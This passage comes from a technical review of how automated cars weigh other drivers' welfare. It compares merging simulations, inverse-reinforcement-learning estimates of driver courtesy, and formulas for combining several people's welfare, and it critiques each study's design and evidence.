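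The drivers also follow closely. At their preferred speed of 25 metres per second, they want a gap of 13.5 metres, which is the distance they cover in half a second plus one metre. A five-metre car centred in that gap would have about four metres at each end. A follow-up paper, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), uses the half-second gap for drivers it classes as aggressive and lists 1.5 seconds as typical.

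The automated cars learned by trial and error when to change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. Each car's reward combined its own driving performance (distance, speed and smoothness) with other vehicles' welfare, in proportions set by an SVO angle. Toghi and colleagues split the welfare part into separate terms for automated cars and human drivers, so that they could train cars whose reward ignored human drivers' welfare. A successful merge earned a large bonus. The cars shared sensor data but not their planned actions. To keep the learning stable, the team trained one car at a time while the others' behaviour stayed fixed, then copied what it had learned to all of them.

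When all four cars took human drivers into account, they learned to divide the work. One slowed down and moved into the left lane, which opened a space in front of the traffic it was holding back, while the others sped up to get out of the way. After the merge, this car found a slower driver ahead of it and moved right again. Over 2,000 test runs with a human-driven car on the ramp, the team could compare this group with a group in which just one car was considerate:

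| Considerate automated cars | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| Four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

Merges also failed in most runs when all four cars were selfish, and when they counted one another's welfare but not human drivers'. An automated car on the ramp did better among selfish cars because it took more risks, but it still failed to merge more than a third of the time.

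The gap between 74.4% and 12.2% is largely a result of how the test was designed. Toghi and colleagues set up the scenario so that no single car could make the merge possible, and they left out starting positions that made merging too easy. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often merges fail on real roads, or how much one car that counts other drivers' costs would help there.

The bonus complicates the comparison with selfish cars. The reward formula multiplies it by the sine of the SVO angle, which is zero for a selfish car, so selfish cars never receive it. The team describes the bonus as the dominant signal in training, with about ten times the effect of the other terms. The experiment shows that cars can learn to open a gap together when they are rewarded for doing so. It is weaker evidence that a general concern for other drivers' speed and comfort would produce the same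 behavior, because no version of the cars had that concern without the bonus.

Valiente and colleagues varied the simulated drivers instead. The cautious ones had target gaps of three seconds and six metres and a politeness factor of 1, while the aggressive ones had target gaps of half a second and one metre and a factor of 0. With four automated cars among eighteen such drivers, the advantage of considerate cars over selfish ones grew as the drivers became more aggressive, both in crashes avoided and in distance travelled. Both kinds of car had a safety check that vetoed actions likely to cause an immediate collision, so the advantage does not come from selfish cars driving recklessly. Here too, though, the selfish cars did not receive the bonus. The crash rates in the paper's tables compare different neural-network designs, so they do not measure the benefit of consideration itself.

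The automated cars performed worst when they were trained among cautious drivers and then tested among aggressive ones. The cautious drivers left room for the merging car, and the automated cars apparently learned to rely on that. Cars trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted best. All of these simulated drivers followed the same formula with different settings. If cars trained on one setting can do this badly on another, cars trained on formulas may also do badly among people.

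### Why neither extreme did best

Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at a range of SVO angles between 0° and 90°. They scored each angle by averaging the share of runs with a crash and the share with a failed merge, and an angle between the two extremes scored best. A car at 0° isn't rewarded for making room, while a car at 90° isn't rewarded for its own speed, smoothness or distance, which are also part of driving well in a group.

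Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained a single car to join a two-lane highway from a ramp. The car's own reward was for speed, reduced if it went faster than the car it would end up behind. The other drivers' reward was higher when the car chose a large gap, stayed near the middle of it and entered at least as fast as the car following. Poots tested each of three angles in 100 merges, with traffic that again followed the intelligent driver model. A quarter of the drivers in the lane next to the ramp were uncooperative.

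| | 0° (selfish) | 45° (equal weight) | 90° (others only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges badly placed in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed when merging (m/s) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

Most of the selfish car's conflicts came from pulling out in front of faster traffic. The car at 90°, which gave its own ride no weight, entered fast enough for the driver behind, but its reward no longer discouraged it from getting too close to the car ahead. It braked hard in four of its seven conflicts, and in the other three only another driver did. The car at 45° had just two conflicts in total, so other drivers did not measurably benefit when the merging car ignored its own ride.

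With only 100 merges per angle, these differences could be due to chance, and one collision against none is no evidence of an effect. If the angle made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 against 2 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 against 2 about 17% of the time.

The traffic was also sparse. In the medium setting, 810 cars an hour entered the lane beside the ramp at 26 metres per second, or one every 116 metres. In the setting that Poots calls hard, the average spacing was still 92 metres, and the number of merges with hard braking at 45° rose from two to five. With gaps this long, a car can be courteous just by timing its entry well. Toghi and colleagues left only 13.5 metres between cars, so somebody on the highway has to give something up to let another car merge.

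### Who gains time?

A merge can become safer without changing anyone's travel time. It can also save the merging car time while delaying the cars behind it. Neither change necessarily increases the number of cars that get through.

Most of the crashes that Toghi and colleagues report are failed merges counted a second time. Cars in their simulator cannot stop on the ramp, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. Real drivers usually stop and wait, so many of these crashes would be delays on a real road. The two rates still differed in the team's tests of how much each car should know about its surroundings, where merges failed in 1.7% to 5.0% of runs and crashes occurred in 8.3% to 10.4%.

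In the same simulations, human and automated cars both travelled further on average when the automated cars were considerate. That could mean traffic flowed better, but part of the increase may come from avoided crashes, since a car that hits a barrier travels no further. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that opening a gap for one driver slows down a whole group. They answer that the slowdown fades as it spreads backwards, because the gaps between cars absorb it. However, they report only averages for all human drivers and all automated cars, which do not show what the drivers directly behind the gap lost.

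Poots did not measure other drivers' delay or the total flow. The higher merging speed at 45° probably meant that the cars behind lost less time, since a car that enters at 24 metres per second disturbs traffic moving at 26 less than one that enters at 21. It also suggests that the merging car can be considerate without being worse off itself, at least when there is plenty of room.

Some newer controllers reward cars for the speed of traffic as a whole. Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026), in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, trained sixteen automated cars on a highway with a merging road. The reward at each moment includes

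$$0.5\,\bar v_{\text{highway}} + 0.9\,\bar v_{\text{ramp}},$$

where the two $\bar v$ are the average speeds on each road. It also has penalties for collisions and waiting, and terms for each car's own speed, fuel use and comfort. The cars all learn from the sum of these terms, so each one's comfort counts equally for every other car, and no car has a selfish objective of its own to weigh against the rest.

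The averages do not treat drivers equally. Suppose twelve cars are on the highway and four on the ramp. If one ramp car speeds up by 1 metre per second, the ramp average rises by a quarter of that and the reward by 0.225. The same gain for one highway car adds about 0.042 to the reward. Through these two terms, a driver on the ramp counts more than five times as much as a driver on the highway, and the last car left on the ramp counts even more. This may help to clear the ramp, but the ratio depends on how many cars are on each road, which is an odd reason to give one person's time more weight than another's.

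Bin Mohaya and Seiler's cars drove faster on average and collided less than cars that follow the intelligent driver model, but used slightly more fuel. They did not train a version without the traffic-wide terms, so the improvement could come from the learning method or from the cars' individual rewards. Higher average speed also doesn't necessarily mean higher flow, the number of cars that pass a point each hour, because flow also depends on how densely the cars are packed. Every car in the simulation was automated, so the study did not test how the cars treat human drivers, which Bin Mohaya and Seiler leave to future work.

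Han, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms*, count simulated human drivers' speed in the average used to reward their automated cars. The cars have to reach the correct lane for going straight or turning on a four-lane road, a slightly different task from merging from a ramp. In steady traffic, they argue, conditions change so slowly that the reward barely distinguishes good actions from bad ones. They therefore reward each automated car for its progress towards its target lane rather than for its position, and report faster learning, smoother traffic and better safety. But the conventional reward they set out to improve also averages every vehicle's speed, so the comparison tests how to train a car on a shared reward and doesn't show whether the reward should be shared.

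### A shared outcome without a shared objective

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that cars from different owners will not share an objective. They study forced merges in which each car pursues its own speed, comfort and safety, and they work out conditions under which the cars' interaction is a "potential game". In such a game, whenever one car alone changes its behaviour, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that car's total reward. A car that increases its own reward in this way therefore also increases the potential, which is the same for all the cars. Under the theory's assumptions, a standard learning method leads the cars to an equilibrium, where no car can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

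An equilibrium is not necessarily considerate. Take the ramp car from the earlier example with invented numbers, which lost 1 unit by entering ahead and 4 by entering behind, while braking cost the driver 6 and a collision cost 100. If the collision costs the driver 100 as well, this is a potential game, with the potential here written as a cost:

| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
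| Car enters ahead | 7 | 101 |
| Car enters behind | 10 | 4 |

Entering behind while the driver holds speed has the lowest total cost and is an equilibrium, but cutting in while the driver brakes is also an equilibrium. If the car cuts in, the driver would crash by holding speed and the car would lose time by dropping back, so neither will change course alone. Learning can end at either outcome, depending on where it starts. With a welfare term at λ = 1, the car merges behind, because entering ahead of a driver who will brake has a total cost of 7, while entering behind one who holds speed has a total cost of 4.

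### Recorded drivers and real ones

Yan and Liu also tested their trained cars on recordings of real traffic and report that the cars did better than the recorded human drivers on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort. Recordings contain real spacing and hesitation, which the formulas lack. But each recorded driver was reacting to the car that was there, so a recording cannot show how they would have reacted to a more courteous or pushier one.

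The type of test may affect collision rates as much as the controller does. Poots lists collision rates for five merging controllers. The three tested in their developers' own simulations, including RACE-SM, have rates of zero, while the two tested on recorded highway traffic have rates of 0.51% and 4.2%. The simulations may have been easier or the controllers may have been better, so the list gives little reason to trust a rate of zero.

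Some of this research has involved people, though mostly as a source of data. Poots mentions a study in which Okuda and colleagues built a model of driver behaviour from 28 participants in a driving simulator, then used it to control a merging car. Such a model can capture how willing people are to let a car merge, which neither the intelligent driver model nor a best response represents.

In the simulations of Sun, Toghi, Valiente and Poots, no person decided whether to brake or take a gap. In Toghi and colleagues' work, the simulated driver on the ramp takes a gap whenever it satisfies the lane-change formula. A person might doubt that the gap is meant for them, and would have only a few seconds on the ramp to decide.

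## Do human drivers count each other's costs, and should robots copy them?

Most simulated drivers in merging studies follow formulas, but real drivers may give some weight to one another's costs. If they do, a robot needs to account for that weight to predict their behavior, and designers could also copy it into the robot's objective. Sun et al. and Schwarting et al. both looked for this weight in the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) dataset, which contains the paths of real cars on American highways.

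### Working backwards from behaviour

Both teams used inverse reinforcement learning, which takes recorded movements and searches for the weights that best explain them. People don't always choose the best trajectory, so Sun and colleagues assume only that a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its cost falls:

$$P(u \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(u)}}{\int e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u}.$$

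Here $\Phi(u)$ lists the features of a trajectory $u$, such as its total jerk, and θ holds the weight on each feature. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The integral covers every trajectory the driver could have taken, which is too many to compute, so the team approximates it by assuming that each recorded trajectory was at least better than its close neighbours.

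The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this can reveal the weight drivers put on other people's costs. Cutting in close had a cost of 2 for the merging car and 5 for the driver behind, while leaving a large gap had a cost of 3 for the merging car and 1 for the driver behind. If drivers had only these two options and cared only about themselves, the formula predicts that 27% of them would leave the large gap. Suppose the recordings show that 80% do. The formula gives that figure when λ is 0.6, so 0.6 is the estimated weight these drivers put on the cost to the driver behind.

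### The courtesy term and recorded lane changes

Sun and colleagues selected 153 lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They used 100 of them to fit two cost functions, one purely self-interested and one that also included the courtesy term. Then they used each cost function to plan trajectories for the other 53 lane changes and compared these with what the drivers had done.

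The version with courtesy fitted the first 100 lane changes better, but an extra feature nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, and the team treats this only as a sanity check. The 53 held-out lane changes are a stronger test, because a useless extra feature should not help there. The trajectories planned with courtesy were also closer to the human ones on these lane changes, on average. They left more room for the driver behind than the self-interested trajectories.

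So the courtesy term helps to predict how people change lanes. Whether it measures courtesy is less certain, because adding it changed the other weights drastically:

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
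| Courtesy (λ) | – | 98,900 |

With courtesy included, the weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100 and the weight on jerk rose by about as much, making jerk some 12,000 times more important relative to speed. The drivers' main concern appears to shift from holding their speed to having a smooth ride.

One explanation is that the self-interested model left out an important cause of the drivers' behavior, which distorted its estimates for the other causes, and adding the missing one corrected them. The other explanation is that the features overlap. A driver who merges smoothly into a wide gap has low jerk and also barely inconveniences other drivers, so 100 lane changes may not contain enough information to tell the two motives apart. Many combinations of weights could then fit almost equally well. Refitting the model to different subsets of the lane changes would show whether the weights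 are stable, but Sun and colleagues give a single value for each weight, with no margin of error.

Noisy data adds to the doubt. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, notes that NGSIM has a lot of measurement noise, including physically impossible values for jerk. Jerk is the feature whose weight rose most when Sun and colleagues added courtesy.

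### Courtesy or caution?

A driver who leaves a large gap also lowers their own risk of being hit from behind. Suppose drivers in the invented example give no weight to anyone else, but this risk adds 2.4 to their own cost of cutting in close. The formula again predicts that 80% will leave the large gap, so the recordings fit a selfish but careful driver as well as they fit a considerate one with λ = 0.6.

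The self-interested cost function of Sun and colleagues penalises closeness, but the term it uses, $e^{-d}$, falls below 1% of its maximum by the time $d$ reaches 5. If they measured distance in metres, their selfish driver has almost no safety reason to leave more than about one car length. Real drivers want more space than that for their own sake, and this preference may have been counted as courtesy.

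The sample also contains only completed lane changes. It would leave out a driver who saw that a gap was tight and stayed in their lane out of consideration for the driver behind, as well as one who was too nervous to go.

A driver's motive may not matter for predicting the next lane change on the same highway, but it matters in new situations. A driver who leaves room out of caution has no reason to slow down for a car still far from the end of its ramp, while a considerate driver might. Recordings of drivers who opened a gap when they had nothing to gain would be better evidence of concern for others.

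### Estimating a driver's orientation during a merge

Schwarting and colleagues' planner estimates a separate SVO for each nearby driver during the interaction. The team first learns the drivers' rewards from NGSIM by inverse reinforcement learning. On the road, the planner predicts what a driver would do at each of several candidate SVO angles, assuming that everyone chooses a best response to everyone else. It treats an angle as more likely the closer its prediction is to what the driver actually does. The planner uses this estimate to predict the driver's next movements, and updates it with new observations.

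This is useful when a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the team's simulation, two egoistic drivers held their speed and the car waited. A third, altruistic driver slowed down, and the car turned through the gap.

To test the predictions on real drivers, the team used 92 merges from a ramp into congested traffic. The baseline was a model in which each driver plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes:

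| Model | Squared position error, relative to the baseline | Reduction from the baseline | Reduction from the egoistic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver plans alone | 1.0 | – | – |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 | 5% | – |
| Game with the best fixed SVO | 0.821 | 18% | 13% |
| Game with continually estimated SVO | 0.753 | 25% | 20% |

Part of the paper's headline 25% improvement comes from modelling the merge as a game at all. Comparison with the egoistic game is a fairer measure of what SVO adds, and it gives an improvement of about 20%. Both figures measure the reduction in squared error. The typical distance from the true position is about 11% smaller than with the egoistic game.

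Some of that improvement may come from having an adjustable number for each driver. The team chose the best fixed angle separately for each interaction, and any parameter that makes a simulated driver more or less willing to give way would probably have helped. Comparing the angle with another adjustable parameter, such as how much of a hurry the driver is in, would show whether concern for others is the right thing to adjust.

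The estimates also change quickly. In one merge, a driver in the highway lane left no room at first and looked egoistic. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. A person's preferences are unlikely to swing back and forth within seconds, so an angle that follows every movement of the car describes what the driver is doing more than it explains why.

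Merging drivers looked more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). On the SVO scale, competitive drivers will give up some of their own reward to leave someone else worse off, which few merging drivers are likely to want. They need to get in before the lane ends, and if the learned rewards understate that urgency, the model can fit their pushiness only with a lower, more competitive SVO angle.

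Schwarting and colleagues also note that SVO can be estimated only when the interaction has a real effect on the drivers. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate at first, converged once the two cars began to compete for the same space, and drifted away afterwards. A robot therefore has the least information about a driver's orientation at the start of an encounter, when it has the most options.

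### A selfish driver can look generous

*SocialTraj* (2025) applies SVO estimation to another merge from Interstate 80. A car travelling at about 16 metres per second wanted to move into the lane of a car travelling at a steady 7. The slower driver's estimated angle rose quickly to about 135°, which the paper interprets as strongly altruistic. But at 135° the SVO formula gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, as though they wanted to be worse off. A simpler explanation is that the driver was going slowly for some other reason, such as traffic ahead, and happened to leave an opening.

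Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, try to separate the two kinds of motive. Their planner estimates both a driver's SVO category and how much the driver cares about headway, travel time and avoiding effort. In a simulated merge, all four surrounding drivers were egoistic, and one changed lanes only to get more space in front. The robot used the gap this left, and the paper describes it as having correctly inferred "cooperative intents". That mistake about the motive did not harm the merge. After one second of observation, the true combination of category and preferences was among the most probable, but other combinations had similar scores.

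The same team's follow-up, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested the approach on 6,774 trajectories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The average error stayed below 4 metres for predictions up to nine seconds ahead, which is a good result for the model as a whole. But the paper doesn't compare this error with that of a version in which every driver is egoistic, so it doesn't show what the social part contributes.

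### Newer recordings and other places

More recent studies use larger datasets, but none settles the question of motive. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars in several American cities. An algorithm grouped the vehicles by how they moved, and the team labelled the two groups "cooperative" and "defective". Automated cars were in the cooperative group more often than human-driven ones, both when they changed lanes and when another car moved in ahead of them.

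However, the features behind this grouping include how long the lane change took, the angle at which the car crossed into the new lane, and how much it accelerated. A car that moves gently to keep its own passenger comfortable would therefore count as cooperative. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are open to interpretation. Because the dataset has inaccuracies, they present the study as a demonstration of a method rather than a source of firm conclusions.

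They also estimated how often a lane change is a social dilemma, where both drivers do better if both cooperate, but each has a reason not to. That reason may be greed, if a driver can gain by exploiting a cooperative one, or fear of being exploited. They found a dilemma in about 4% of cases for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind. Schwarting and colleagues had described driving as a sequence of social dilemmas. The difference may be partly due to traffic, since Schwarting's group studied merges into congestion, whereas many lane changes in a city take place with plenty of room.

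Song studied discourtesy, using highD to try to predict which drivers would cut into a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane. When his models predicted a cut-in, they were right at most 51% of the time, and they caught at most 49% of the actual cut-ins. Their overall accuracy exceeded 75%, but drivers stayed in their lane in about 78.5% of the samples, so always predicting "stay" would be about as accurate.

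An older model that Song used for comparison was right in only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions. Its developers had reported more than 91.5% accuracy for lane changes in general, on NGSIM recordings. The two figures measure different things, but they are a reason not to assume that a model of drivers fitted to one set of recordings will work on another. Song's models assume that drivers compete and include no weight on the other driver's welfare, so we can't tell from them whether adding one would improve the predictions.

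There is some evidence that drivers pay attention to how considerate others are. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided recorded merges by whether the surrounding driver gave way or competed for the space. Merging drivers appeared to rely on different information in the two cases, such as different distances and relative speeds.

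Driving habits also vary from place to place. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) compares drivers in New York City with a group it labels ISR, presumably in Israel. When the other vehicle was some distance away, the New Yorkers tended to speed up as they approached an intersection, while the ISR drivers tended to slow down. The paper suggests that the New Yorkers were using the empty space and that the ISR drivers may have been hesitating. It concludes that a robot car's controller may need to reflect such differences.

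### Should a robot be as considerate as a human driver?

Even a perfectly measured weight would only describe how considerate drivers are. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, warning that inverse reinforcement learning may produce a good model of human drivers without producing an objective that anyone would want a car to have. Drivers are sometimes late, angry or distracted, and a weight fitted to their behaviour reflects this.

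The main argument for matching humans is predictability. Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably, and argue that an automated car must therefore be as human-like as possible. They cite a 2018 analysis of crashes in California in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of cases, and say many of these crashes happened because the car did something the human didn't expect. The percentage alone doesn't establish that, since rear-end collisions are common between human drivers too, but the explanation is plausible. For example, a car that brakes on a fast road to let someone in may please that person but surprise the driver behind.

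Predictability matters most where drivers would cooperate if they could trust each other. Most of the dilemmas that Chung and colleagues found were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a driver gains by taking advantage of a cooperative one. In a stag hunt, each driver does best when both cooperate, and holds back only for fear that the other won't. A robot that reliably cooperates removes that fear, even if it is no more generous than the people around it.

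Designers who want a car to match human drivers still have to decide which drivers to match. The average New Yorker may be a poor model for a car elsewhere. Matching drivers on a ramp could mean making the car more competitive, an option that Schwarting and colleagues mention.

Copying λ alone isn't enough either, since its effect depends on the scale of the other costs. Sun and colleagues fitted their value of 98,900 together with weights of 67,000 on jerk and 196 on speed. To drive like the people in the recordings, the car would need their whole cost function, including how much they care about themselves.

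Sun and colleagues want automated cars to be courteous, perhaps more so than today's drivers. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers may want to make a cooperative car prosocial, and cite research finding that prosocial people are fairer and more considerate than individualists.

A car can be more considerate than a human driver without becoming less predictable. If it merges with a larger gap, the driver behind has less to react to. If it waits for oncoming traffic before turning left, it does what most drivers expect. It becomes less predictable mainly when it gives up a right of way that others expect it to use. A designer could therefore have the car give other people's costs more weight than human drivers do when it chooses gaps and speeds, but still have it follow local custom about who goes first.

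Designers can also choose λ without recordings of human drivers. If they measure both parties' costs in the same unit, such as seconds of delay, then setting λ = 1 gives everyone's time equal weight and minimises the total loss. They would still have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one hard brake, but they could ask people directly. Intermediate weights did best in simulations by Toghi and colleagues and by Poots, which offers some support for a middle value, although those results depend on how each team scored its cars.

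An equal weight (λ = 1) also makes an empty car more courteous, without the higher λ that Sun and colleagues suggest for it. It has no passenger to delay or jolt, so its own costs are lower. In the invented example, merging behind instead of leaving a large gap cost the car 3 extra units and saved the driver 1, so a car with a passenger wouldn't merge behind. If the car's costs are only a quarter as large when it's empty, merging behind costs it 0.75 extra units and still saves the driver 1, so the empty car does merge behind.

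## Whose welfare counts when several people are affected?

In a simulation where a robot car must use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, a courteous planner first lets the oncoming human driver pass. Sun and colleagues repeated the simulation with another car behind the robot. When courtesy was weighted heavily enough, the robot backed up to block the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed, and only then went around the obstacle.

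Blocking was the best plan because the welfare term included only the oncoming driver. The baseline was a fully helpful robot, so the driver's baseline cost was that of passing undisturbed by either car. If the car behind pulled out and made the driver slow down, the robot's courtesy term would rise, even though another car had caused the delay. Some invented numbers, with λ = 2, show the effect:

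| Plan | Robot's own cost | Oncoming driver's cost | Cost to the car behind | Total if only the oncoming driver counts | Total if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 1 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | **9** |
| Reverse and block | 6 | 0 | 5 | **6** | 16 |

If both count equally, the robot will never choose to block, however much weight it gives their welfare, because waiting is better for the robot and also for the other two combined. Sun and colleagues describe the car behind as an agent, not a person. They doubt that blocking is practical on real roads, but suggest it for situations where humans have priority over automated vehicles. That is reasonable only if the car behind has no passengers.

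They also acknowledge that it is difficult to be courteous to everyone. They suggest that their courtesy term makes this easier because it only requires the car to avoid inconveniencing people. But whether it does depends on the baseline used to measure inconvenience. If two drivers want the same gap and the baseline is a fully helpful robot, each driver's outcome is compared with how they would fare if they got the gap. The car then inconveniences one of them whatever it does.

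### Ways to combine people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out several formulas for a robot that affects more than one person. The robot learns to do its own task, and afterwards other people use the same space. It may not know who they will be or what they will want, so it works with a set of possible value functions. A value function $V(s)$ gives the total reward someone can expect from then on if the robot leaves the world in state $s$. On its last step, the robot receives

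$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s'),$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, $s'$ is the state it leaves behind and γ discounts later rewards. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the paper calls "caring coefficients", do the work of λ. There are three versions of $F$:

- Expected value, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$, weights each possible value function by its probability.
- Worst case, $\min_{V} V(s')$, uses whichever possible value function gives the lowest result.
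- Losses only, $\sum_V P(V)\min\{V(s'),\,V(s_0)\}$, gives no credit for leaving anyone better off than in the initial state $s_0$, which serves as the baseline.

If the robot can tell people apart, it can give each person $i$ a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$. With $v_i$ for the reward that person $i$ can expect, averaged over the robot's uncertainty about what they want, the welfare term becomes either a weighted sum or the result for the worst-off person:

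$$\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i(s') \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma\min_i\, \alpha_i\, v_i(s').$$

The worst case and the worst-off person are easy to confuse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next person to use a kitchen has a severe allergy. The worst-case formula treats the allergy as certain, while the worst-off formula gives it a weight of only 1% when calculating that person's welfare, then compares the result with the welfare of the other people affected.

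In the worst-off formula, the effect of a person's coefficient also depends on whether expected rewards are positive or negative. They are negative in the experiments because each step subtracts a point, so doubling someone's coefficient makes them look worse off and the robot protects them more. If expected rewards were positive, doubling the coefficient would have the opposite effect.

### What the formulas did in simulation

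The experiments take place in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In a revised version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) added four tests in a shared kitchen, using the expected-value formula with both coefficients set to 1:

| What the considerate robot did | Its extra steps | Next person, after a selfish robot | Next person, after the considerate robot |
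|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the fridge | 1 | could not finish | no extra steps |
| Disinfected the kitchen after using peanuts | 2 | could not finish | no extra steps |
| Put the salt back within reach | 1 | could not finish | no extra steps |
| Switched on the oven | 1 | no extra steps | saved 2 steps |

For comparison, the team tested a robot that planned as though it would be the next user. It cleaned up the peanuts, but not thoroughly enough for someone with an allergy.

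In the kitchen, the robot could help while giving up almost nothing, and only one other person was affected. In a less one-sided test from the 2021 version, two agents each have to make a box at the same time, and both need the only key to the workshop.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
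| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's welfare is enough to make it do so. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves the wait from one agent to the other without changing their total points.

The choice of formula matters more when a robot cannot suit everyone. In another test, six agents entered a room from different places to play with a doll, and the first decided where to leave it. When it used expected value, it left the doll close to most of the others. When it used the worst case, it minimised the distance for whoever had furthest to walk. When it counted only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have inconvenienced one agent. That formula ignores gains, so anyone who benefits from the present arrangement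 has something close to a veto over changing it.

Maximising expected welfare can neglect a minority. Alamdari and colleagues had a robot leave a mail-room key for five others. Two of them could enter the nearest room, four could enter a room further away, and all five could enter a distant common area. With a weight of 1 on the others' welfare, the robot used the nearest room. It used the further room at a weight of 5 and the common area at 25. Including the fifth person raises the share with access from 80% to 100%, which justifies one extra step at a weight of 5. A formula based on the worst-off person would score the two rooms equally, since the fifth person is locked out of both, and the robot would choose the common area at a much lower weight.

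A separate coefficient for each person can bring back the problem of the blocking car. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells one of the earlier experiments with named characters. Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Bob also wants to reach the exit. With no weight on Alice's welfare, the robot crosses the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces Bob to take the long way.

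The robot can spare Alice its own footsteps without a fence, so the fence saves her only the 20 points she would lose when Bob crosses. At a weight of 10, those points count as 200, which easily justifies spending 50 on the fence. If everyone's points count equally, the fence leaves the group at least 30 points worse off.

All these worlds are tiny, and the robot already had the others' value functions. *Be Considerate* does not address how a robot could acquire realistic ones.

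### The smallest total or the fairest split?

Suppose a car has two ways to merge, which delay three drivers by different amounts:

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Sum | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 s | 0 s | 8 s | **8 s** | 8 s |
| Option B | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s | 9 s | **3 s** |

Adding up the drivers' welfare favors A, while protecting the worst-off driver favors B. When delays are small, there is a good case for the sum. If drivers are equally likely to be in any of the three positions, each loses an average of 2.7 seconds per merge under A and 3 under B, so over many merges everyone does better with A. The worst-off formula also doesn't account for how many people are delayed to protect one driver. It would delay a hundred drivers by 7 seconds each to spare one driver a delay of 8.

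The argument from averages fails when the burden keeps falling on the same people, such as cyclists, or when one bad outcome is too serious for later gains to make up for it. In those cases, a formula based on the welfare of the worst-off person is more attractive.

The 2024 paper has no new experiments, but it suggests a compromise called the generalised Gini function, which gives larger coefficients to people who are worse off. In the example, B is the better choice once the most delayed driver gets more than 3/8 of the total weight. Equal weights give that driver 1/3, so a slight preference for the worst-off is enough to change the decision. Alamdari and colleagues also suggest using a vote to combine the values of people within a subgroup. A majority vote would pick A by two to one, even if the third driver's delay were 80 seconds.

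Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several principles in one planner. It scores each trajectory on the average risk to road users, the differences between their risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A further term gives less weight, but never zero, to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three scores to train a car, but treats all road users equally.

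The score for differences would be a poor guide on its own, because delays of 3, 3 and 3 seconds score better than delays of 0, 0 and 1, even though the first set leaves everyone worse off. Option A is better on the average and option B is better on the other two scores, so the choice between them depends on how the designers weight the principles.

### Should a crowd count for more?

If the objective sums other people's welfare, their total weight grows with their number. Suppose cutting in saves a car 10 seconds and delays each driver behind it by 2 seconds. With λ = 1, the car holds back if there are more than five drivers behind it. If the planner uses the drivers' average delay instead, that delay is 2 seconds however long the queue is, so the car always cuts in.

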